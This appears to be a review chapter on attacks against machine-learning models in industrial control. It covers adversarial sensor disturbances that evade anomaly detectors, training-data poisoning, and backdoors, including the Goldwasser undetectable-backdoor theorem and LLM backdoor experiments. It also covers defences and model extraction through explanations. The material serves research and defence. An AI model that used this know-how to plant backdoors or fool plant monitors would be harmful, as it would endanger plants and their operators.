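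*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) examines whether detectors that do well on a simulator also do well on a real plant. Blakely tested 11 detectors, from old statistical methods to neural networks, on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on records from a working liquid-sodium test loop with 143 data channels. Blakely added attack-like disturbances, kept within each channel's permitted range, to recordings of normal operation, using the same rules for both plants. The detectors were allowed false alarms on at most 0.1% of normal readings, or about three a day for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds.

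On the simulator, the better of the two neural detectors flagged all the readings affected by a drifting sensor. On the real plant it flagged 10%, and neither neural detector flagged more than 12% of affected readings for any of the nine disturbances tried there. The best of the four statistical detectors flagged nearly every affected reading for seven of the nine. One of the four is principal component analysis, a decades-old method that learns which readings normally move together. Even a detector with a low rate may flag enough readings to alert an operator, but an engineer who had chosen a neural detector based on its simulator results would have been badly misled.

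The real and simulated plants also run different processes, so simulation alone may not explain the drop. Blakely did not optimise the disturbances against the detectors, as an attacker with white-box access would. The results therefore measure how well the detectors catch a fairly capable intruder who ignores them, and a more determined intruder could presumably evade them more often. The results still support running a simple statistical detector alongside a neural one. Blakely recommends keeping detectors that measure different kinds of quantity, because one may perfectly detect a disturbance that another misses entirely.

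Researchers have also tried adversarial training on detectors. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes altering recorded attacks on a water-treatment testbed so that detectors can train on more varied examples. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) tests this defence on intrusion detectors, which monitor network traffic instead of the physical process. After retraining, the detectors classified the manipulated traffic correctly, but the accuracy of one hybrid network dropped to about 52%, even when manipulated samples made up only 5% of the retraining samples.

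### How realistic the attacks are

Most tests on fault classifiers let the attacker alter every reading at once. Real plants often have separate controllers for different stages, and an intruder who takes over one can falsify only the readings from its sensors. Erba and colleagues found that attacks worked less well as the attacker controlled fewer readings. Replaying old normal readings increased the number of alarms unless the attacker controlled about 95% of the readings, because a partial replay breaks the usual correlations between sensors. Computers that collect readings from the whole plant, such as the historian, therefore need stronger protection, since an intruder there could falsify readings from every stage. Sensors could also sign their readings cryptographically so that the receiver could detect any change made in transit, but many older field devices do not support this.

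Physical laws restrict the attacker further. Suppose the water tank has a floor area of 20 square metres, with 3 cubic metres a minute flowing in and 1 flowing out. The depth must rise by 0.1 metres a minute. If the gauge shows a steady depth, at least one of the three readings is wrong, and a short program can detect this without a neural network. To avoid detection, an attacker would also have to falsify the flow readings and the pump current, because the current normally tracks the inflow.

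These checks need some tolerance for noise, and the changes in adversarial examples are small enough that many may fit within it. Checking over a longer period helps if the error is always in the same direction. An inflow reading that is wrong by only 0.1 cubic metres a minute implies a depth error of 3 metres after ten hours, which no reasonable tolerance would allow. An attack that needs only a few seconds of false readings would escape the longer check.

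Nobody knows how much protection physical laws give in practice. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reports that detectors reject changes that ignore the links between sensors, but that newer attacks preserve those links and no one has measured how much a conservation law limits the attacker's choices. The closest evidence comes from outside industry. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) found that physical constraints substantially reduced the success of attacks on models that interpret disturbances in Wi-Fi signals.

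Redundant sensors also help, since an attacker has to falsify all of them consistently, but the fault-tolerant software that manages them hides or corrects suspect readings to keep a plant running. *Fault Tolerance vs. Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* finds, on Tennessee Eastman data, that this masking significantly reduces the share of attacks a detector catches. Engineers could reduce this problem by sending the detector the original readings.

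A test that ignores how readings reach the model can greatly exaggerate the danger. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a convolutional network used at CERN's Large Hadron Collider to help operators align crystals that steer stray particles into an absorber. The network uses signals from two radiation monitors. The software rescales each stretch of signal before the network receives it, and a disturbance in the beam affects both monitors at once.

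In a standard white-box test that did not account for either of these facts, the network appeared to keep its answer on only 9.5% of the test inputs. The real software could never have produced many of the manipulated inputs in that test. With the rescaling included and changes limited to plausible noise, the network kept its answer on 79.4%. Adversarial training raised this share to 86.2%. For changes twice as large, it raised the share from 39.2% to 57.8%. Accuracy on unaltered signals also rose slightly, from 93.9% to 94.3%. Fink and colleagues suggest that the manipulated examples served as extra training data, which the project was short of.

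The network classifies overlapping stretches of signal, and operators look for a trend over several of them instead of trusting a single output. They also found that, on one recorded scan, a single plausible disturbance made the network misclassify several consecutive stretches. Waiting for several matching results is therefore weaker protection than it seems, because the overlapping stretches share most of their data. The tests search for adversarial examples without covering every possibility, so 86.2% is an upper estimate of how often the network would resist such disturbances, and only a proof could give a guaranteed figure.

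Nearly all of these studies manipulated existing data. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used simulator output, Nafez and colleagues used stored photographs, and Fink and colleagues and Blakely used recordings from real machines. Tests on existing data do not show how a plant would react to the attack. In a running plant, a false reading could make a controller move a valve, which would change later readings and might expose the attacker or worsen the damage. Erba and colleagues, by contrast, also demonstrated their attacks in real time on a physical industrial testbed.

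Erba and colleagues recount how the Stuxnet malware changed the speed of nuclear centrifuges and reported false sensor readings to hide the change. It did not need to fool a neural network, and an intruder with that much control over a plant's data may have simpler options than adversarial examples. Adversarial examples become more useful to an attacker where a neural network's output directs equipment without a person checking it, or where a neural network is the main way of detecting problems.

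## Tampered training data and supplied models

An adversarial example exploits a weakness that a model already has, but someone who can change the training data or the model itself can create a new weakness and exploit it later. The change may happen months before the model reaches the plant, at a company the plant's engineers have never heard of.

Poisoning means corrupting training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wishes. It may make the model perform worse, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a particular trigger, such as a certain mark in a photograph or pattern in a sensor's readings. A supplier can plant a backdoor without poisoned data, by altering the training program or the finished weights. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists data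 poisoning and model poisoning as separate attacks.

### From the sensor to the update

Suppose a water company orders an anomaly detector for a treatment works. The table covers the detector from its first training data to its later updates.

| Step | Who could alter the data or the model | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors record normal operation | Anyone who can reach a sensor or its cable | Operators, if the false readings conflict with other sensors |
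| Staff export and label the records | Anyone who can edit the historian, or staff by mistake | Process engineers who compare the export with the plant's logs |
| The supplier picks a pretrained network to start from | The network's developer, or whoever hosts the file | The supplier, if it tests the network; rarely the plant |
| The supplier trains the detector | The supplier's staff, or an intruder in its systems | An auditor who can see the data, the code and the random numbers |
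| The supplier delivers the file | Anyone who controls the download server or the installer's laptop | The plant, by checking a digital signature |
| The supplier or the plant retrains the detector | Everyone above, again | The plant, if it repeats its checks each time |

Periodic retraining lets even an attacker with little access tamper with a detector's training data. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) considers an attacker who can replace, reprogram or recalibrate a sensor, or send false readings along its cable, but cannot enter the protected network beyond the controller. Plants retrain detectors periodically to keep up with drift, and the new training data include any false readings. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants to make a tank overflow by reporting a low level while it is full. Training on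 enough false data may make the detector accept this reading, which would otherwise raise an alarm.

Both papers assume that the plant retrains only on data that raised no alarm. The attacker therefore has to falsify data gradually, but slow falsification can look much like the drift that retraining is supposed to follow. A plant could keep the first version of its detector and run it periodically on new data. That would expose a slow shift, though engineers would still have to decide whether the process had changed or only the readings.

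Plants sometimes use federated learning to train one model together without sharing their data. Each plant trains a copy on its own records and sends back only the changes to the weights. According to the survey *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, one participant's changes can insert a backdoor that standard validation does not detect into the shared model. The other plants cannot inspect the data behind those changes, because federated learning is meant to keep that data private.

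### The effect of a little bad data

Training data can also be contaminated by accident. An archive of normal operation may include readings from a past attack because nobody labelled them, the recorded attack times are slightly off, or someone merged two exports carelessly. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how much harm this does. They trained 11 detectors on normal readings from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. They then added attack readings to the training data, or noise to some of the normal readings, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the original training set.

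The table shows six of the detectors. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of attacks that raised an alarm, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder (neural) | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor, which compares a reading with its nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
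| Plain autoencoder (neural) | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| One-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a reading from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The sequence autoencoder, which examines 30 consecutive readings at a time, started with the highest score, but almost all of its drop came when randomly chosen attack readings amounted to only 1% of the original data. An autoencoder trained on attack readings later rebuilds similar ones well, which shrinks the mismatch that should raise an alarm. A nearest-neighbour detector is even more vulnerable, since a few matching records can make an attack look familiar. Principal component analysis summarises the whole data set, so a small share of bad readings hardly affects it. However, it missed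 about 31% of attack readings even with clean training data.

The test probably exaggerates the danger in one way, because Ozbek and colleagues took the added readings from the same recorded attacks as the test readings. The detectors had therefore trained on parts of the attacks they were supposed to catch, and a new kind of attack might benefit less from the tampering. The test may also understate the danger, because they set each alarm threshold on clean, correctly labelled data, which a plant with a corrupted archive might not have. Adding noise did little harm, but they tried only one strength of noise. Like Blakely's tests on manipulated readings, the results support running a simple statistical detector alongside a neural one.

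### Why acceptance tests miss a backdoor

Plant engineers who test a detector on a trusted set of labelled attacks would notice a fall in F1 from 0.88 to 0.44 before accepting the detector. A backdoor causes no such fall, because the model gives normal outputs for every test input that lacks the trigger, and the engineers do not know what trigger to include.

If each of the tank network's four input readings has two decimal places, a trigger that requires one particular combination of those decimals occurs in one of 100⁴, or 100 million, cases. A million random tests would have about a 1% chance of including it. If they did include it, the engineers would see one wrong answer in a million and would probably put it down to ordinary error.

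*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes the two usual measures of a backdoored model: its accuracy on clean inputs and its attack success rate, which is how often the trigger produces the attacker's chosen output. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the accuracy.

A backdoored model can be almost as accurate as a clean one on ordinary data. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) studied a model that detects and locates voltage faults in a simulated power grid, using a standard test network. The attacker could alter some of the training data and take part in the training. On ordinary data, the clean model was 87% accurate and the backdoored model 84%. When fault data contained the trigger, the backdoored model tended to classify it as normal operation. The attack worked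 when 10% of the training samples contained the trigger, and worked better when more of them did.

A buyer would receive only one of these models, with no clean version to compare it with. On 500 test cases, chance can move a score of 84% by about three points either way. However, Jean and Kuniyilh gave their attacker a good deal of access, so the result is more relevant to a dishonest supplier than to someone who has tampered with one sensor.

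### What "undetectable" means in the 2022 theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some settings no practical inspection can find a backdoor that testing misses. The paper considers a client who hires a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier works well, but the company secretly keeps a key. With the key, the company can change the classifier's output for any input by altering that input slightly.

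The word "undetectable" has an exact meaning here, borrowed from cryptography. Let D be any test that runs in a feasible time and outputs 1 if it judges a model suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

|Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[D(honest model) = 1]| ≤ ε(n),

where n measures the length of the key and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. In other words, every feasible test flags backdoored models almost exactly as often as honest ones. A difference may still exist, but finding it would take an impractical amount of computing. The honest models in the comparison are those that the same training method would normally produce.

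Goldwasser and colleagues proved separate results for an inspector who can only query the model and for one who has all its weights.

| | Query access | Full access |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector has | Outputs for any inputs the inspector chooses | The architecture, weights and training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Random Fourier feature models, and ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
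| What must be true | One-way functions exist | For the Fourier models, certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard; for the ReLU networks, finding a faint pattern in random data is hard |
| What an outsider can do after seeing manipulated inputs | Nothing new | Manipulate other inputs in the same way |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them, including the digital signatures used in the query-access result. If they do exist, an inspector who can only query the model cannot find even one input on which it differs from the original. A plant is in this position when its supplier withholds the weights. An inspector who has the weights might recognise the backdoor's mechanism, because the construction does not hide it, but still could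 not find an input that triggers it.

The full-access result is stronger but covers far fewer models. A random Fourier feature model passes its inputs through a layer of cosine functions with fixed random weights and trains only the final layer. The dishonest company uses the correct training program and data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who repeated the training with the same numbers would get the same model and find nothing wrong. The client can prevent this tampering by supplying the random numbers or generating them jointly with the company. This protects a client who is only renting computing power, but is much less protective if the company also chooses the data and designs the model.

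The full-access result does not cover most networks used in plants. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the result applies to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas a pretrained model has fixed weights that follow no known formula. The theorem therefore neither rules out detecting a backdoor in a deep inspection network from its weights nor provides a way to do it. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the result to a restricted class of deep networks, which must have a fixed random first layer. They also note that the 2022 backdoor for Fourier models gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples that are at least as strong.

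An attacker who can only poison data is weaker than a dishonest supplier. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved this for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. To plant one, the attacker needs a training procedure that can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

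The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs with the trigger, but a plant may have none until after an incident. The proof also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting a backdoor and from removing it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Training a model a little further on clean data is an unreliable way to remove a possible backdoor. The 2022 paper shows that a supplier can build a network that the usual kind of further training leaves completely unchanged, although an engineer who noticed the unchanged weights would have good reason to be suspicious. The paper also proposes averaging the model's outputs over many slightly altered copies of each input. This works against triggers much smaller than the alterations, but a supplier who knows about the defence can use a larger trigger.

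A more ambitious reply, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), shares two of the earlier paper's four authors. It compares its defense to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The method works out what the model's output for a suspicious input should be from its outputs for other inputs, and never relies on the output for the suspicious input itself.

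Suppose a refinery's model estimates the flash point of diesel, and the true flash point rises almost linearly with the temperature of a distillation tower. An engineer wants an estimate at 230°C but fears that this input carries a trigger. The model gives a flash point of 60°C for a tower at 200°C and 63°C at 210°C. The straight line through those points gives 69°C at 230°C, regardless of the model's own output there. When the model has many input variables, the procedure picks random pairs of points that lie on a line with the suspicious one, extrapolates from each pair and takes the median. Most pairs should give accurate estimates because the model is accurate on most inputs.

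The procedure needs only query access and makes no assumption about how the supplier built the model. The model must be accurate on average, which the plant can check with a modest number of test samples. The true relationship in the process must be close to linear or, in another version, to a polynomial, and the inputs must follow a known distribution. In the linear version, they must be spread evenly over their range. For yes-or-no inputs, another method produces an entire clean model, but it requires the true rule to have a simple structure, like that of a shallow decision tree.

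These conditions are hard to meet in a plant. Sensor readings usually stay within narrow, related bands, so they are not spread evenly. The basic linear method also multiplies errors. To guarantee an output within a given tolerance, it needs a model whose usual error is at most that tolerance divided by 20 times the number of inputs. With 50 inputs and a tolerance of 1°C, the model would have to be accurate to within 0.001°C on nearly all inputs. A refined version needs much less accuracy if the noise in the true relationship is random. But if a process is that close to linear, the refinery could fit a linear model to its own records instead of using the supplier's network. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

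### Cleaning the training data

A plant that holds the training data has better options, at least for forecasting. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that an attacker can disguise the trigger but must still put the false forecast in the training data. Suppose the attacker wants a model to forecast electricity demand 20 megawatts too low whenever the trigger appears. A model trained to minimise squared error learns the average demand recorded after the trigger, so those records must also be 20 megawatts too low on average. Each poisoned event makes the backdoor easier to learn but also adds evidence that the data were tampered with.

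Their program, SafeTime, looks for unusual stretches of data that are more alike than readings from the same time on different days. It then replaces the suspicious values with estimates from the other channels, and the plant trains its forecaster on the repaired data. Obioma and colleagues tested it on traffic, weather and electricity data with six kinds of forecaster and four published attacks. The trigger raised the attacks' success rate by as much as 0.998 before the defence and by no more than 0.096 after it. SafeTime identified 99.8% of the attacked channels. It also found 351 of the 352 channels attacked by an adversary who could run the whole defence in advance and adjust the poison to avoid it.

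*TimeGuard* (2026) adapted 13 older defences from classification to forecasting, where they did poorly. When an attacker poisons only some channels, the clean ones dilute the evidence, and a network learns the poisoned examples so quickly that they soon look no harder than the rest. Pruning neurons that clean data seldom activates and training further on clean data helped only partly, and both needed data that someone had already verified.

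SafeTime assumes that the attacker has altered only a minority of channels and that their values can be predicted from the rest. In the traffic and electricity data, the other channels explained at least 92% of the variation in a typical channel. Sensors in a plant are often just as closely related, which would help. The method also compares readings at the same time of day, so a plant that makes products in irregular batches would need a different basis for comparison.

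None of this helps a buyer who receives only a finished model. Such a buyer can try trigger inversion, in which software searches a model for input patterns that reliably produce a suspicious output. In Kaneko's experiments on language models with known kinds of backdoor, examples labelled by an existing method of this kind were enough to reconstruct trigger rules of up to moderate complexity, but more complex rules required more examples. If such a search finds nothing in a plant's model, the model may be clean or the trigger may be of a kind the software cannot find.

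### Provenance, signatures and component lists

Plants can also keep better records of where data and models come from. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* recommends recording the origin and handling of data, known as provenance, as part of the remedy for poisoning. For weights altered in transit, it recommends supply-chain assurance.

To check provenance, a plant can compute a hash of each day's readings as they arrive and store it where users of the historian cannot change it. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if any reading does, so the plant can detect later edits by recomputing it. This check will not detect readings that were already false when the sensor sent them, or genuine readings from an attack that an engineer mistook for normal operation.

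A supplier can sign a model by computing a hash of the file and signing the hash with a secret key. The plant checks the signature before installing the file. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since the holder of the key signed it. This protects against a tampered download server or a careless installer, but not against a dishonest supplier, an intruder who changed the model before it was signed, or someone who has stolen the key.

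A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a product. CISA and its partner agencies advise plants to require one from suppliers of equipment with embedded AI, and to ask where the AI models came from and where they are hosted. According to their guidance, the minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, though a working group of the G7 countries has discussed additional entries. An ordinary list might name a pretrained network and its version without identifying the data it was trained on. A list also can't show whether a component contains a backdoor, and the plant has to trust the supplier to make the list complete.

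Lists of the models each product depends on are mainly useful after someone else discovers a problem. If researchers find a backdoor in a widely used pretrained network, a plant with good lists can find out the same day which of its cameras and detectors depend on that network. Installing a replacement may take much longer, because updates often require halting production and plants delay or skip them, as Chigullapally and colleagues note. CISA advises operators to specify in their contracts when they can switch off a product's AI features, which would let the plant stop using the affected model while it waits.

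## How much opacity itself adds to the risk

A backdoor works because nobody at the plant can find it, which suggests that opacity is itself a security weakness. Chigullapally and colleagues list "black box decisions" last among seven vulnerabilities of industrial AI, arguing that without insight into a model's reasoning "attackers can subtly alter the data and achieve the desired output". They make this argument in three sentences, with no experiment and only one reference, a 2018 essay on interpretability. Elsewhere they use "black-box" to describe unpredictable decisions caused by poor training data, a different problem that can also affect interpretable models.

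If a plant's engineers came to understand their network completely but left it unchanged, every altered input that had caused an error before would still cause one. Their understanding would reduce the risk only if they used it to correct weaknesses they could now see or to find the cause of an incident more quickly.

### Weaknesses that a readable model would share

Most attacks on industrial models do not depend on opacity. An attacker could push the weighted sum of 50 readings below its alarm threshold, even though a weighted sum is one of the easiest models to read. In the poisoning tests by Ozbek and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour detector lost more accuracy than either autoencoder, although anyone can check how it reached a result by looking up the matching records. The 9-metre tank rule is a single line, but someone who falsifies the depth gauge can still make the tank overflow.

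The other six vulnerabilities in the survey's list include unchecked training data, unverified software libraries and overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. All six could affect a model that engineers fully understood. One of them arises because a model's outputs give away too much information. Chigullapally and colleagues warn that if the outputs contain no random noise, an attacker can work out by trial and error which inputs matter most.

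Opacity and vulnerability can also occur together without either causing the other. An inspection network takes thousands of pixels as inputs, which makes it hard to understand and also lets an attacker combine thousands of tiny changes. Even with a perfect explanation of the network, an attacker could still change all those pixels. A smaller model with fewer inputs might be both easier to understand and harder to fool, but it would be harder to fool because of its size.

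### Weaknesses that opacity hides

Opacity adds risk when it keeps engineers from finding a weakness they would otherwise have fixed. One of the four valve rules that fitted the tank's records shuts the valve when depth + 2 × inflow − 0.15 × current exceeds 9. An engineer who read this rule would ask why a higher pump current should keep the valve open, and would probably reject it. With an inflow of 3 and the true current of 30, the rule shuts the valve at 7.5 metres, but a false current reading of 50 would delay this until 10.5 metres. If a network had learned the same dependence, engineers could put it into service without noticing the problem.

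The mismatch between how networks compute and how people reason handicaps the defender more than the attacker. An attacker needs to find only one input that works, and can search for it by computer without understanding the model, while the defender has to worry about all such inputs.

But defenders can run the same kind of search, and adversarial training can fix some of the weaknesses they find without anyone learning what caused them. This reduces the harm from opacity, except where a backdoor has a trigger that no practical search would find. Readable logic also does not help if nobody reads it, or if the plant's operators know about a weakness and leave it in place.

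### Finding the cause of a wrong output

Suppose the tank network leaves the valve open at 9.4 metres. It outputs the same single number whatever caused the mistake, and each possible cause needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Evidence from outside the model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone falsified a reading | A separate gauge disagrees, and network records show an intruder | Remove the intruder and restore trusted readings |
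| A sensor broke | A separate gauge disagrees, and the sensor fails a bench test | Repair or replace the sensor |
| The plant drifted away from the training data | The readings are right, and errors have grown as equipment aged | Retrain on recent data |
| Training left a flaw | The readings are right, and the original model makes the same mistake on similar old records | Correct the training data or the design |

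Misdiagnosing an attack can make it worse. Engineers who mistake an attack for drift may poison the model by retraining it on the attacker's readings. If they mistake the attack for a broken gauge, they will replace a working instrument and leave the intruder in the computer network.

With the written rule, only the gauge, the controller or the valve can be at fault, so the search is short. When an anomaly detector with 50 sensors goes wrong, any of them could be the cause. If a technician needs half an hour per sensor, checking them all takes 25 hours. A reliable explanation that narrowed the search to three sensors would cut this to an hour and a half.

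Even a perfect explanation of a model's error would not complete the investigation. It might show that the model kept the valve open because the current reading was too high, but a faulty sensor or deliberate tampering can cause a high reading. Engineers would have to examine the sensor, its cable and the network records to find out which. They would have to do the same for a readable model, so opacity adds only the time they spend tracing the error to an input.

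Engineers can sometimes trace a wrong output to the input that caused it without an explanation of the output. CISA and its partner agencies recommend keeping a timestamped log of a model's inputs and outputs, and recording the AI under an identity distinct from those of users and other machines. With such a log, engineers can rerun the same version of the model, replacing one suspect reading at a time with an independent measurement. If the output becomes correct, they have found the input responsible. This works well for one broken sensor but badly for an adversarial example that spreads tiny changes over many readings, because correcting any one of them barely changes the output.

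An accident and an attack can look similar. Chigullapally and colleagues describe a near-accident at a European car plant, where poor lighting and reflective surfaces caused a robot that works alongside people to misjudge the position of their hands. They also report that simple stickers have misled vision systems. In either case the robot would misjudge where the hand was, and an investigator might have to inspect the lamps, the surfaces and the camera images to identify the cause.

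In their list of AI risks, CISA and its partners treat lack of explainability separately from the manipulation of data and models. They say lack of explainability makes errors harder to diagnose and correct, and systems harder to audit. The effects they name are longer recovery, more complicated troubleshooting, lower availability and risks to functional safety. This is a narrower and more plausible claim than the survey's, since it mostly concerns what happens after something has gone wrong. They give no measurements, so the guidance does not show how long the usual delay is.

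The cost of a delay in diagnosis depends largely on whether the plant can run without the model. Suppose opacity adds 20 hours of diagnosis to each of four incidents a year. If the plant can fall back on conventional control, losing €500 an hour in efficiency, the extra diagnosis costs €40,000 a year. If it has to stop production, losing €20,000 an hour, the cost is €1.6 million. CISA advises operators to plan how they would bypass or replace an AI system. It also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run the plant manually, which would make the fallback slower and less safe.

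Audits raise a similar problem because regulators may require a record of how an AI system reached its decisions, which the agencies acknowledge may be hard to produce. The agencies encourage operators to explore interpretable models and explanation tools where possible, but call it an "open question" whether explanation techniques are adequate for OT.

### Copying a model by querying it

Opacity might be worth keeping if it hindered attackers more than engineers. Secrecy hinders attackers somewhat, but it hardly protected the fault classifiers of Pozdnyakov and colleagues against very small input changes computed on a substitute model.

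Building such a substitute is called model extraction. The attacker collects many inputs together with the model's outputs and trains a copy on them. Researchers usually measure success by fidelity, the share of new inputs on which the copy and the original agree. A faithful copy may be valuable as a product, and it also lets an attacker test manipulated inputs without setting off the plant's alarms.

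Readable models are at least as exposed to extraction as opaque ones. *Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems* (2024) cites successful extraction of both decision trees and deep networks. A weighted sum of four readings has five unknown numbers, four weights and a constant, so an attacker can determine it from five suitable exact outputs. Extracting a large network generally takes far more outputs, so its complexity protects it to that limited extent.

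An intruder in a plant may be able to copy a model without sending it any queries. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds produces 2,880 pairs of inputs and outputs a day, and someone who can read the plant's data historian may be able to collect them unnoticed. Nearly all of these pairs will come from normal operation, so a copy trained on them may be wrong about the unusual readings that interest an attacker. A model that answers queries over the internet is easier to explore. Its supplier can limit the number of queries per customer, but this helps less if the attacker can get more information from each query.

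### What explanations give away

Explanations can provide that extra information. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of which concern model extraction. The most revealing kind of explanation is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. For a ReLU network, these rates are the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on in the formula for the current on-off pattern, so each gradient discloses part of the model itself.

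In one experiment they cite, a copy of a small network for handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when each returned only the predicted digit. In theory, for a ReLU network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h neurons, and under certain assumptions, the number of gradient queries needed grows in proportion to h log h, while the number of label queries must grow at least in proportion to d × h. With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons, and ignoring constant factors, that is a few hundred gradient queries compared with 100,000 label queries.

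A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have produced a different result, such as "the valve would have shut at 9.1 metres". This helps an operator, but it also shows where the model changes its decision. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) used these explanations to build faithful copies of models with few queries. Oksuz and colleagues report that, on one standard data set, the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. Later researchers used counterfactuals to recover decision trees exactly. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a broader review, also found that attackers can copy models with fewer queries when they have explanations than when they have only predictions.

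More recent work suggests that some common explanations reveal much less. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-examined *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), an attack that uses explanations to copy interpretable models such as decision trees. They tested six data sets and five types of model with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score how much each input contributed to an output. Knowing which inputs scored highest gave the attacker no systematic advantage over choosing inputs at random.

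LIME also reports ranges, such as a depth between 6 and 7.5 metres, and knowing their limits raised the copy's fidelity by up to 41 percentage points. But by default LIME takes those limits from the quartiles of a background data set, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them independently. Magara and colleagues built an attack that never requests an explanation. On models with continuous inputs, its copies were 7.0 points more faithful than those of the original attack with full explanations, and 16.3 points more faithful than when the service withheld the ranges.

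Their attacker had realistic data, saw the probability of each class and knew what type of model to copy. They also tested only the default settings of LIME and SHAP, and warn that the results may not extend to neural networks. Still, they show that researchers should compare an attack that uses explanations with the best attack that doesn't, because otherwise researchers will overestimate how much the explanations help the attacker.

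Withholding explanations protects a model only partly. Oksuz and colleagues point out that an attacker can often derive them from the model's outputs or from a copy of the model. Slightly distorting explanations may not help much either. In one study of image models, it changed the accuracy of the attacker's copy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

Explanations can also reveal the readings behind them. In other studies in the same review, researchers reconstructed people's private data from their explanation reports, including reports from commercial cloud services. The reconstruction was exact when the model was linear and the scores that SHAP estimates were computed exactly. In a plant, an attacker might recover the temperatures and flows of a secret production recipe in the same way. Operators should therefore guard stored explanations as carefully as the readings.

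### Who should see inside a model

Keeping the weights secret protects a supplier's investment and forces an attacker to build a copy, which takes time and may leave traces. It may also protect customers' processes, because CISA warns that information about a plant's measurements can persist in a model trained on them. Giving more people copies of the weights creates more opportunities for theft.

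Withholding the weights from auditors as well as attackers makes audits much weaker. An auditor who can only query a model cannot prove anything about it for a whole range of inputs, and has less chance of recognising a backdoor. Withholding the weights also adds only modest protection if an attacker can use a copy of the model instead. Full access allows tests that are otherwise impossible, although the auditor may still not understand the network.

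These arguments conflict less than they seem, because the supplier can choose what each person sees. An auditor can examine the weights at the supplier's premises, on a computer with no network connection. Operators mostly need to know which sensors influenced an alarm, and they can see this in the control room without anyone sending raw gradients over the internet. Lists of known failures, or of the conditions the training data covers, are more useful to the plant than to most attackers. CISA advises that suppliers tell operators if they discover signs that an AI system can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

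### The record of real attacks

Very little public evidence shows how often attackers exploit models in industrial plants. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near-harm, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, with real examples, run by the US research organisation MITRE. Neither description shows how many cases, if any, involve an attack on a model in a plant.

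Large incident counts can be misleading here. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) draws on 7,714 incidents, but they concern applications of language models. Of the 6,639 with usable labels, 6,297 came from software vulnerability databases, where an entry may describe a flaw that nobody has exploited.

The prominent industrial attacks of 2026 targeted programmable logic controllers rather than deep-learning models. In July, hackers attacked water systems in several US states, and some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). By early August, dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The alleged attackers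 were Iranian.

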